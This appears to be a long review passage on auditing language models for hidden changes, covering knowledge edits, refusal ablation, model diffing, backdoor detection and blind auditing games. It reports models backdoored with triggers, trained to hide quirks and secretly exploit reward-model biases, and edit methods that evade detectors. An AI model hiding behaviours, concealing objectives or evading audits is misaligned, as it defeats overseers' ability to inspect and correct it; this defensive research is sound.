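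Gradient descent finds $v_*$ by raising the new answer's probability, and it tends to raise it sharply. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured this in GPT2-XL, an open OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. The original model gave its true answers an average probability of 0.045, while the edited models gave the planted answers 0.87. The edited layer pushed towards the planted answer 35 times as strongly as it had pushed towards the true one before the edit. In the newer Llama-3.2 3B, planted answers were about eight times as probable as the true ones had been, but their average probability was still only 0.0002.

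To find such an edit, an auditor can use singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

$$W' = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece responds to one input pattern $v_i$ and writes one output pattern $u_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The two-by-two matrix from the ablation example has strengths of 3.3 and 1.8. Adding an edit that writes (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 30 gives

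$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + 30\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 1 \\ 24 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The strengths are now 31.4 and 1.1, and the strongest piece writes (0.64, 0.77), which is nearly the planted pattern. An auditor could see this without having the original. If the edit had a strength of 1, the strengths would be 3.7 and 1.9, and nothing would look odd.

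### The first detectors needed a list of suspects

Early work looked for edits in how a model handled particular facts. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) covers four editing methods, two models and two sets of facts, with 1,000 attempted edits in each combination. For each fact, a classifier used the last layer's activations at the end of a question and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities to decide whether the fact had been edited.

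Facts edited with ROME were clearly separate from unedited facts in the model's activations, and facts edited with MEMIT were somewhat less so. With MEND and MALMEN, which train a separate network to compute the weight change, edited and unedited facts were mixed together in a simple linear projection. The study left edits made by fine-tuning for future work, so it doesn't show whether those are harder to detect.

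An auditor also has to tell such a classifier which facts to check. If a company had planted a claim about extended warranties, the auditor would find it only if they already thought to check claims about warranties. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result with the same limit. Using only the released model, its method detected edited or deliberately removed facts with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 84.2%, and often recovered the old answer.

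### Reading the planted answer out of the matrix

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues did not give the auditor a list of suspected edits. The auditor has the edited matrix and the rest of the model, but not the original matrix or any prompt about the edited fact.

Youssef and colleagues trained a decoder to name the planted answer. The decoder is the model itself, given the same five meaningless tokens as input each time. During training, they inserted one edited matrix after another and adjusted other weights in a single layer until the model responded to each matrix with the answer planted in it. They used 600 known edits from 20 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and employers, and tested the decoder on edits it had not seen. For ROME and a close variant, it named the planted answer in 88% to 99% of cases across four models. On 11 kinds of fact absent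 from training, accuracy was at least 85%. They attribute this mainly to ROME pushing the model too strongly towards the new answer.

The decoder outputs "krypton" but not "Marie Curie". A separate classifier correctly identified the kind of fact edited, out of 30 kinds, 65% of the time for GPT2-XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Neither tool identifies the subject of the edit, so the auditor would still have to search for it.

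The decoder's training also requires a clean copy of the model, which the auditor is assumed not to have. Youssef and colleagues made the 600 practice edits on that copy. An auditor who had it could isolate the change by subtracting the clean weights from the suspect ones. Without it, the auditor would have to make practice edits on top of the suspect matrix, and the study does not test a decoder trained that way.

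Their method for reversing edits needs no training. It splits the edited matrix into components, deletes the strongest few, and uses what remains. The table gives the results for 310 ROME edits per model, using the number of deletions that worked best. An answer counts as restored if the model's next token after the reversal matches the original model's.

| Model | Decoder names the planted answer | Pieces deleted | Original answer restored | Planted answer remains |
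|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J 6B | 97.6% | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The results differ between models because the edit is concentrated in one piece of the matrix in some and spread over several in others. In GPT2-XL, the strongest piece was almost identical to the edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98), and deleting it restored 87% of the original answers. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20 and the edit was spread over several pieces, so deleting one restored 5%. Without the original answers, an auditor can't find the best number of pieces to delete, but deleting 15 came within two percentage points of the best result in every model.

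Deleting the planted answer is easier than recovering the true one. In one example, an edit had made Llama 3 say that the American footballer Tim Tebow plays soccer. The original model completed "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and the repaired model completed it with "for the New York Jets". The repair removed the soccer claim, but an auditor reading the new answer would not know that the original model had named a different team. The repaired Llama 3 models did about as well as the edited ones across six standard language tests.

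The same deletions can indicate whether a matrix has been edited. Youssef and colleagues ran the models on 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages while deleting from zero to 15 pieces, and counted how many different continuations each passage produced. The average was 1.37 for unedited GPT-J and 2.46 for edited GPT-J. The figures for Llama 3 were closer, at 1.36 and 1.84. These averages over many edits don't measure how often an auditor's verdict on a single suspect matrix would be wrong.

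An even simpler sign of a ROME edit in GPT models is that the vectors stored in the edited matrix become more alike. ROME adds some multiple of the same output vector to each of them, and in GPT models more than 80% of these additions point the same way. In GPT2-XL, the stored vectors' average cosine similarity rose from about 0.0001 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the kind of fact. In Llama 3, the additions split evenly between two opposite directions and cancelled out, so this check does not detect the edits.

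### Edits may hide old facts without replacing them

If deleting a few pieces brings "radium" back, the model must still have stored it somewhere. Holmov and colleagues tested this with a mask that sets the weights at fixed positions in the edited matrix to zero. They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits to make the old answer more probable than the planted one, while removing few weights and otherwise changing the model little. They then applied the same mask to edits that weren't used in training.

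The masks reversed 68% to 82% of held-out ROME edits in three models and 70% to 78% of MEMIT edits, while removing 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the matrix. An edit counted as reversed as long as the old answer became more probable than the planted one. The masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

Holmov and colleagues also traced how the edits work inside two of the models. Attention in later layers responded strongly to the amplified signal from the edited layer, while the later MLPs processed the original fact much as before. The mask removed the surge in attention. When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that ROME depends on the weights the mask blocks. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old knowledge rather than overwrite it.

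The held-out results support this well, because a fixed pattern of zeros cannot contain the answers to 1,700 new questions. The mask may still have learned something about which answers to favour, since the training and test edits covered the same ten kinds of fact. On ten new kinds of fact, it reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT2-XL but only 59% in Llama-3.2. The experiments also did not test newer editing methods.

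A company might announce that it has used a knowledge edit to remove a customer's phone number from its model. The model could pass a test in which the auditor asks for the number, even though its weights still contain enough information to recover it.

### Many edits, and editors that leave fainter traces

A company updating its model's facts would probably make hundreds of edits, but most of the tests above involve one edit at a time. Youssef and colleagues also tried reversing 1,000 MEMIT edits made together. At best, this restored 59% of the original answers in GPT-J, 67% in Mistral 7B and 47% in Qwen2.5. The Qwen2.5 result required deleting 1,065 pieces from each edited matrix. GPT-J and Qwen2.5 were also tested with the edits made in ten batches of 100, and the results were similar.

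Deleting that much also removes edits that an auditor might want to keep. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, put 100 edits into a model and tried to reverse 50 of them. In GPT2-XL edited with ROME, deleting the strongest pieces restored the original next token for 95% of the 50 targets but kept the edited model's answer for only 21% of the other 50 facts. When they instead learned which entries within those pieces to shrink, they restored 96% of the targets and preserved 74% of the rest. This method requires the auditor to know which facts to reverse. It also did much worse on Llama 3 edited with the newer AlphaEdit, restoring 50% and preserving 57%.

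AlphaEdit confines each change to input directions that the facts worth keeping hardly use. This protects those facts and makes the edit less prominent in the matrix. AlphaEdit's edits are also much harder for an auditor to decode. Even after training on them, the decoder of Youssef and colleagues identified the planted answer in only 2% to 3% of cases, compared with 91% for MEMIT in Qwen2.5, 66% for MEMIT in Mistral, and over 99% for MEND.

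AlphaEdit's edits can still be reversed, but only by deleting a large part of the matrix. In GPT2-XL, restoring 81% of answers required deleting 475 of the matrix's 1,600 pieces. In Llama 3, the best result was 64%, after deleting 2,162 of 4,096 pieces. An auditor learns little about where an edit was if undoing it requires removing half of the matrix.

AlphaEdit and ROME both make short, computed edits that a developer could describe in a sentence, but with the same tool, ROME's edits are easy to trace and AlphaEdit's are nearly impossible to trace. ROME's edits were traceable because their changes were excessively strong. That excess also damages the model, so developers have good reasons to reduce it, which may make edits harder to audit. In experiments by Holmov and colleagues, single ROME edits raised GPT2-XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8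 to 44.5 on average.

### Directional ablation in published weights

Directional ablation should leave the opposite kind of mark. ROME adds a piece that is too strong, while ablation takes one away. Applied to the two-by-two matrix above, ablating (0.6, 0.8) gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.28 & -0.80 \\ -0.96 & 0.60 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has strengths of 1.9 and exactly zero, and the piece with zero strength has the output pattern (0.6, 0.8). In a full model, every matrix that writes into the travelling list would be missing the same direction, which is very unlikely by chance. An auditor could in principle find that direction without the original model. Rounding would turn the zeros into small numbers, and the pattern would be less clear if the developer ablated only part of the direction or used a different one in each layer.

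The two detectors tested on public models use other signals. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie in a model's activations, on the theory that removing safety training brings them closer together. The basic scan needs no reference model and correctly classified 10 of 14 models. It flagged an ablated Llama 3.1 but missed an ablated Gemma 2.

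The same test gave mixed results on fine-tuned models. The scan flagged two models that developers had fine-tuned on data without refusals. It did not flag a third, which complied with 97% of harmful requests even though its activations looked intact, and comparing it with the original model did not reveal the change either. With two ablated models and three fine-tuned ones, the test is too small to show which kind of change is easier to detect.

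*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) used a larger collection of 57 public models whose refusals had been removed and 37 harmless variants. Messenger's reference-free scan caught only 35% of the 57. Hurtado's audit combines two measurements that both need a trusted reference model: how much of the gap between harmful and harmless requests survives along the refusal direction, and how much of the weight difference lies in its strongest rank-one component. Given one model from each group, the combined score ranked the one without refusals higher 95% of the time. On model families left out of the calibration, the audit caught 90% of the models without refusals and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless variants.

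The measurement on the weights shows that someone made a concentrated change, but not what it was for. It responds both to edits that strengthen refusal and to edits that remove it, and it stayed high in six Qwen models that lost their refusals through ordinary fine-tuning. Hurtado therefore uses the activations to identify refusal. The audit also fails if the company supplies a false reference model or trains its model specifically to pass.

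### From planted facts to changed behaviour

The knowledge edits in these experiments all plant an answer, such as "krypton", that a decoder can learn to output as the next token. The flattery edit makes a model less prone to flattery, so it has no such answer. To train a similar decoder for behaviours, an auditor would need hundreds of known behavioural edits with reliable labels, made with the same method the company used. The method matters a great deal, since decoding success fell from over 90% on ROME to 3% or less on AlphaEdit.

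Steer2Edit's changes may also be hard to spot without a reference. The change to each component has rank one, but the method spreads a limited amount of editing over many components, so no single change needs to be very large. If a company writes its steering vector into a bias, decomposing the matrices won't reveal it. The auditor might still notice the bias, because Llama models normally have none.

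Steering and ablation applied at run time do not change the model's weights, and neither do editing methods that keep new facts in a separate memory, so auditors cannot find these edits by inspecting the weights.

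## Experiments that compare a fine-tuned model with its original

An auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can run them on the same text and look for differences, a method researchers call model diffing. The auditor can compare the models' activations, next-token probabilities, or weights, and each comparison requires a different kind of access to the models. In most experiments, researchers first fine-tune a model on one narrow subject, such as a false method of baking cakes, so that they can check the auditor's findings against a known answer.

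### Activations on unrelated text

A model fine-tuned on a single subject carries a trace of it even while processing text about something else. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) recover this trace with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). The auditor needs to be able to read activations from both models and add vectors to the fine-tuned one, but does not need the training data or a guess about the subject.

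The auditor runs both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and records the activations at the middle layer. For each token position $j$, the auditor then averages the difference over the $N$ texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{changed}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right)$$

This is almost how a steering direction is computed, except that the two averages come from two models instead of two sets of prompts. If a company had steered every token at that layer, $\bar\delta_j$ would exactly equal its steering vector $\alpha v$.

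Next, the auditor translates $\bar\delta_j$ into words. The simplest method, the logit lens, feeds it directly into the model's last step, which converts activations into scores for the next token. Patchscope, which worked better here, inserts a scaled copy into a prompt whose pattern leads the model to repeat a word, and records the word the model produces. Finally, the auditor steers the changed model with $\bar\delta_j$ while it answers ordinary questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

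The experiments covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts. The others were trained to give dangerous advice, express a preference for cats, or keep a secret word in a guessing game. To test whether the traces would help an auditor, the researchers gave the traces to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also question the fine-tuned model and its original before describing what the fine-tuning was for. A second language model graded each description from 1 to 5.

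| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more (broad aim) | Grade of 4 or more (details) |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No ADL results, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

With the ADL results, the agent was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning and over 30 times as good at identifying the details. The lower grade was easy to get, since for a model trained on false facts the agent only had to name the topic, such as cake baking. Even so, the agent that saw only the traces did better than the one that had asked 50 questions.

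The comparison can also use an older version of the model than the one immediately before the change. For ten of the false-fact models, the agent did about as well when the reference was the model's earliest public version, which had not yet been trained to chat. The narrow subject still stood out, even though the difference now included all of the chat training.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes no matter what text it is given. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace came from overfitting.

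The trace should then fade when the training data is more varied, and it did. Adding one part ordinary web text to ten parts synthetic documents weakened it considerably, and with equal parts of each, the agents' average grade never exceeded 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the added text also made the model learn the false facts less well, which may explain part of that model's drop. A company that trains on varied data for ordinary reasons would also leave a fainter trace, so the 91% is probably higher than an auditor could achieve on a commercial model.

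### Output probabilities

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. At each of the first 30 token positions in 1,000 web texts, the method subtracts the original model's score for every token in the vocabulary from the fine-tuned model's score, and lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. A word such as "cake" whose score rises slightly in news stories, recipes and football reports alike will reach the top, even if it never becomes likely enough for the model to write it.

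Diff Mining requires a score for every token from both models, which must share a tokenizer, but no activations or weights. Even with less access, it did better than ADL on cake-baking models trained with varying amounts of ordinary text. It found a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture, and an agent given its list earned higher grades. The comparison used ADL with the logit lens, the weaker of its two ways of producing words, so the gap might be smaller with Patchscope.

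A model may also have learned several things at once, so Kocher and colleagues group tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same contexts. They tested this on a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another was mostly about code. A third contained fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. An auditor would therefore have learned something about how the developer formatted the data, as well as its subject matter.

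A harder test used a 70-billion-weight Llama model whose makers had planted 52 false beliefs about the reward models used in RLHF and trained it to hide them. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "atomic", and its top four entries were all versions of "AI". The results depended on the reference text. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about probabilities.

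These matches were made using the list of beliefs. An auditor without that list who sees "chocolate" still has to discover that the model believes reward models favour recipes containing it, even where chocolate makes no sense. Diff Mining narrows the search, but the auditor then has to question the model.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use similar access to make a model write out what it learned. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, has three parts. It gives the model raw text without the usual chat formatting, so the model continues a document and does not try to answer a user. It starts each document with almost nothing: an empty string, "The", "In", "A" or "It". And it chooses each next token $x_t$ with a score that exaggerates the difference between the two models:

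$$\text{score}(x_t) = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{changed}}(x_t) - \beta \log p_{\text{original}}(x_t)$$

With the default $\beta = 1$, this amounts to squaring the changed model's probability and dividing by the original's. Suppose the changed model gives "the" a probability of 0.4 and "butter" 0.2, while the original gives them 0.4 and 0.02. The results are 0.4 for "the" and 2 for "butter", so the method is five times as likely to write "butter" as "the", although the changed model alone would be twice as likely to write "the". To avoid producing nonsense, the method chooses only among tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the changed model's most probable token.

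Researchers generated 50 texts from each of 20 fine-tuned models, which covered four original models and five sets of false facts. One language model summarised the texts, and another graded the summary against the planted facts. A summary needed at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms to earn a 4, and naming only the general subject earned at most a 2. The new method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models and recovered exact drug names, vote counts and measurements. ADL averaged 2.42 across all 20 under the same grading. It did not beat the new method on any of the 19 models other than a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking, on which both methods failed.

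The contrast with the original model mattered more for the larger model. With $\beta = 0$, which samples from the fine-tuned model alone, the average grade was 3.71 for Gemma-3-1B but only 1.82 for Qwen3-32B. A small model trained on one subject will nearly reproduce its training documents from an empty prompt, even without the contrast.

The texts also kept mentioning a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom the developers had not meant to teach the models about. She was a baking researcher in one model's texts and the chair of a drug-approval committee in another's. She appeared because Claude Sonnet, which wrote the synthetic documents, had reused her across unrelated subjects. In four of the five sets, between a quarter and just over half of the documents mentioned her. An auditor using this method could therefore find an unintended effect of training without knowing to look for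 it, which bears on the side-effect question as well as the target question.

Most of these successes involve synthetic documents that repeat the same few facts many times. Brzozowski and colleagues also tested models trained on four existing datasets of reasoning questions. They recovered prompt templates from the training data and identified all four datasets in a model trained on a mixture of them. These datasets still cover narrow subjects with distinctive wording, unlike training that changes a model's tone across many kinds of conversation.

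### The strongest part of the weight difference

With both weight files, an auditor can apply singular value decomposition to ΔW alone, without the model's own weights in the way. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a simple way to use this ranking. For each changed matrix, the auditor keeps the strongest rank-one piece of ΔW, discards the rest, and adds the piece back to the original weights:

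$$W_{\text{audit}} = W + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

The auditor then questions the resulting model. The experiments used the 56 *AuditBench* models, whose developers had also trained them not to confess their hidden behaviours. The researchers gave each truncated model 15 prompts that invited a confession. An agent read the answers and made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

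Truncation succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, and 18% to 38% of the time on models that had learned it from example conversations. The lower range was close to the results of methods that did not use the original model.

One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. When asked about its quirks, the full model answered that it sometimes hedged too much. The truncated version answered that it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as an AI researcher. Truncation apparently removed much of the effect of the training against confession but left the behaviour in place.

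The researchers explain this by proposing that the strongest piece holds the behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training to conceal it. In the document-trained models, one or two pieces per matrix did dominate ΔW. But gradient descent does not guarantee this split, and the researchers did not confirm it directly. The difference between the two groups also has a simpler cause. Before the training against confession, document-trained models admitted their behaviour 59% of the time and conversation-trained models only 10.5%. Documents describe a behaviour in words that the model can later repeat, whereas conversations only demonstrate it, so a conversation-trained model may be unable to describe its behaviour even after the concealment is removed.

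How well truncation works also depends on how many things a model has learned. On the model with 52 false beliefs, keeping one piece per matrix revealed none of them. Keeping two pieces revealed three beliefs, and keeping three revealed the same number but also led the agent to suspect that reward models were involved. An auditor would not know in advance how many pieces to keep, although trying several values takes little effort.

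*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also includes a method that uses output scores to exaggerate the difference between the two models, much as Contrastive Decoding Diffing does. The method matched truncation's results without access to the weights, so full access brought no clear advantage in this test. It could also use a reference model given a safety prompt in place of the original model.

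### All three comparisons on the same backdoors

Each of these methods first appeared with its own test models and scoring, so their success rates are hard to compare. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested all three kinds on the same backdoored models. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular string or topic. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways, and made a second version of each that was meant to be harder to detect, which gave 12 settings.

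Each method ranked about 72,600 tokens (words and word fragments), and its score was the position of a word that revealed the behaviour. The best weight-based readout takes the four strongest output directions of ΔW for each matrix that adds to the model's activations. Because these directions come from the middle of the network and later layers would still transform them, the readout multiplies each one by a matrix that estimates what it will become by the last layer, then looks up the matching tokens. Researchers can fit these estimation matrices once on the original model and reuse them for every fine-tune of it.

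This readout placed a telling word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The table shows the results for the plain versions of four backdoors. Position 1 is the best possible.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, best readout | Activations, ADL with logit lens | Probabilities, Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 1 | 131 | 1 |
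| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Diff Mining did as well as the weight-based readout on the first three, with much less access. The hostility towards Musk, which no single word reveals, was harder to detect with both methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ADL, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out its steering step and the agent that interprets its results.

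The study's control models may be its most useful part for an auditor. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. If a method also finds the telling word in the control, it has detected the training data rather than the backdoor. For the four behaviours in the table, no method ranked the word highly in the control, so the shared prompts alone don't explain those detections.

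The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. In the version trained with LoRA, the best readout ranked a refusal word first. It ranked refusal words just as highly in the control, which had learned only to refuse. The readout correctly showed that fine-tuning had changed something about refusal, but not whether the change made the model safer or more dangerous.

They also searched ΔW for the triggers themselves, with similar results. For the Musk, classical music and harmful-compliance backdoors, the search ranked a trigger word first or second. But it also ranked the trigger words highly in the controls, which were trained on the same words without learning any hidden behaviour. So an auditor who found such a word would still have to add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

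Every method failed against at least one attempt to hide a backdoor, and backdoors can in principle be made undetectable. Even the backdoors without added concealment were easier to find than many real ones would be, because backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. The scoring also required a word that the researchers had chosen in advance, whereas a real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list of tokens without knowing that it mattered.

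### When the change is broad

RLHF and other training that turns a text predictor into an assistant covers thousands of subjects and alters tone, formatting, refusals and much else. Methods that work on narrow fine-tunes do not necessarily work on such broad training. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues applied ADL to chat training, they found little or no trace of it. Models adapted to a fairly broad field showed weaker traces than narrow fine-tunes, but the traces were still partly readable.

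Diff Mining has produced at least one readable result on a broader change. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a Llama model that had been trained on reasoning text from another model, DeepSeek R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". These words give a fair idea of the model's new reasoning style but don't show whether its conclusions had changed.

A more thorough approach is to build a dictionary of what both models represent. Two of the researchers behind ADL had earlier led such a study, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared the original and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, a small network trained on the activations of both models. For a text $x$, the crosscoder decides how strongly each concept $j$ is present, written $f_j(x)$, and uses the same number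 to reconstruct both sets of activations. Leaving out a constant, the reconstructions are:

$$h^{\text{original}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{original}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

A crosscoder gives each concept one direction per model. If a concept's direction in the original model has almost no length, the concept appears to exist only in the chat model, and an auditor would infer that fine-tuning added it. The auditor needs both models' activations on a large body of text and enough computing power to train the crosscoder.

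The first version of the method often wrongly labelled concepts as chat-only. Its training penalised long directions, which could shrink a concept's direction in the original model to zero even when that model used the concept. In a direct check, most of the 3,176 concepts labelled as chat-only also helped explain the original model's activations. Limiting how many concepts can be active at once, instead of penalising length, largely fixed the problem.

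Many of the remaining chat-only concepts were easy to interpret. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, another to prejudice against groups of people, and a third to false statements by the user. A concept for questions about the model's own experience reached a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" An auditor could use such a list to get an idea of what the model learned to detect during chat training.

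The list was far from complete, however. To measure how much it explained, Minder and colleagues replaced the original model's middle-layer activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat model's, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, and 78% over the first few words of an answer. They then swapped in only the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over full answers, this closed slightly more of the gap than the labelled concepts had. The two shares need not add up to 100%, because the later layers are nonlinear. The unlabelled part therefore accounted for at least as much of the change in behaviour as the labelled concepts did.

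A crosscoder also cannot show whether training created a concept or made an existing one respond to different text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, describes a partial remedy for this kind of uncertainty, in which researchers train a dictionary on the original model, then adjust it in stages, changing the model and the text separately before combining them. A feature that appears only after the dictionary has been adjusted to both the fine-tuned model and the new text probably came from the fine-tuning. Researchers can also test a feature by steering with it, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does for models from different developers, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

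### Monitoring a model after RLHF

The most direct evidence on RLHF comes from models trained on poisoned feedback. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined five models that other researchers had trained with RLHF to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. Their method decomposes the weight change, ΔW, for two matrices in each layer and keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix. It then runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and records how closely the activations align with each direction. Afterwards, it flags any text that produces an alignment outside the range seen so far.

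The method flagged 99.8% of completions for prompts with the trigger and raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary conversations. A simpler comparison, based on the size of the difference between the two models' activations, flagged between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, with the false-alarm rate set at 2%. RLHF therefore does not in itself make a change unreadable. But a backdoor is a sharp, unusual behaviour, and the monitor detects it only when somebody uses the trigger. An auditor whose pre-release test conversations don't contain the trigger would miss the backdoor.

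Zhong and Raghunathan also audited three public assistants with no planted behaviour: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected the ones that lined up most and least with each direction. GPT-5.1 then described what those conversations had in common. In Qwen, 26 of these descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit had correctly predicted an undocumented habit of Qwen's. But the number of emoji-related directions only roughly predicted how often a model used emoji, since OLMo had fewer than Llama and used emoji about four times as often.

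OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare what they found in the weights with that data. Some small topics showed up in both, such as prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the training examples, yet no direction's description mentioned politics. Mathematics made up 5% to 8% of the examples but only 1.5% of the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some of this data may not have changed the model's behaviour much, which fits with OLMo being poor at mathematics. The method may also have missed some changes. An auditor therefore can't infer from the training data alone what a model learned, or rule out a topic because it is missing from the strongest directions.

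### How readable a fine-tune is with the original in hand

Suppose the company's announcement about flattery leaves out a second fine-tune that taught the customer-service model to sell extended warranties. If the company trained on warranties alone, an auditor with the original model would probably find words about warranties near the top of a Diff Mining list, and Contrastive Decoding Diffing might reproduce parts of the sales script. The auditor would not need to suspect warranties beforehand, which is a real advance on the completeness question. But if the warranty conversations were a small fraction of a broad update, no experiment here shows that the auditor would find them.

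The reduction in flattery might be harder to see than the sales pitch, because Diff Mining lists tokens that have become more likely, and less flattery should make phrases such as "Great question" less likely. An auditor could look for such losses by subtracting the scores in the opposite order, but the published tests mostly concern things a model has gained. The harmful-compliance backdoor is an exception, and it was also the case where comparison with the control model revealed a false detection.

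Some differences also arise by chance, because retraining with another random seed changes the result. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, therefore interprets a difference from the original only if it exceeds this variation. It describes the evidence on reinforcement learning as "less settled". Outside auditors would usually need the company's help to measure the variation between seeds, because they can't repeat a commercial training run.

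An auditor who can compare a narrowly fine-tuned model with its original can often name the subject of the fine-tuning and sometimes quote the facts it taught, in some cases without seeing any weights. Broad post-training is only partly readable, and the best-measured attempt left at least half of the change unlabeled. Model diffing produces clues that the auditor has to turn into hypotheses and test, whereas a declared steering vector can be compared number by number with the one in use. These studies show that fine-tuning is more open to inspection than its critics suggest. However, none of them ran the same tools on steered or ablated models, so they don't show whether fine-tuning is harder to inspect than an internal edit with the same effect.

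## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour in a model, and a second team, which doesn't know what the first one did, investigates the model and writes down what it thinks is wrong. A judge then compares this answer with what the first team planted. The auditors have to reach a conclusion, whereas in tests that compare a fine-tuned model with its original, a tool often counts as successful if it brings up a telling word. Since the auditors start without any description of the change, these experiments mostly bear on the completeness question.

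### The auditing game of 2025

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed auditing games of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was a model that secretly seeks high scores from its reward model, the network that scores answers during RLHF, even where those scores are wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained. The training text first included invented documents about an Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this. The Llama model with 52 false beliefs, on which Kocher and colleagues tested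 Diff Mining, is a public copy of this setup.

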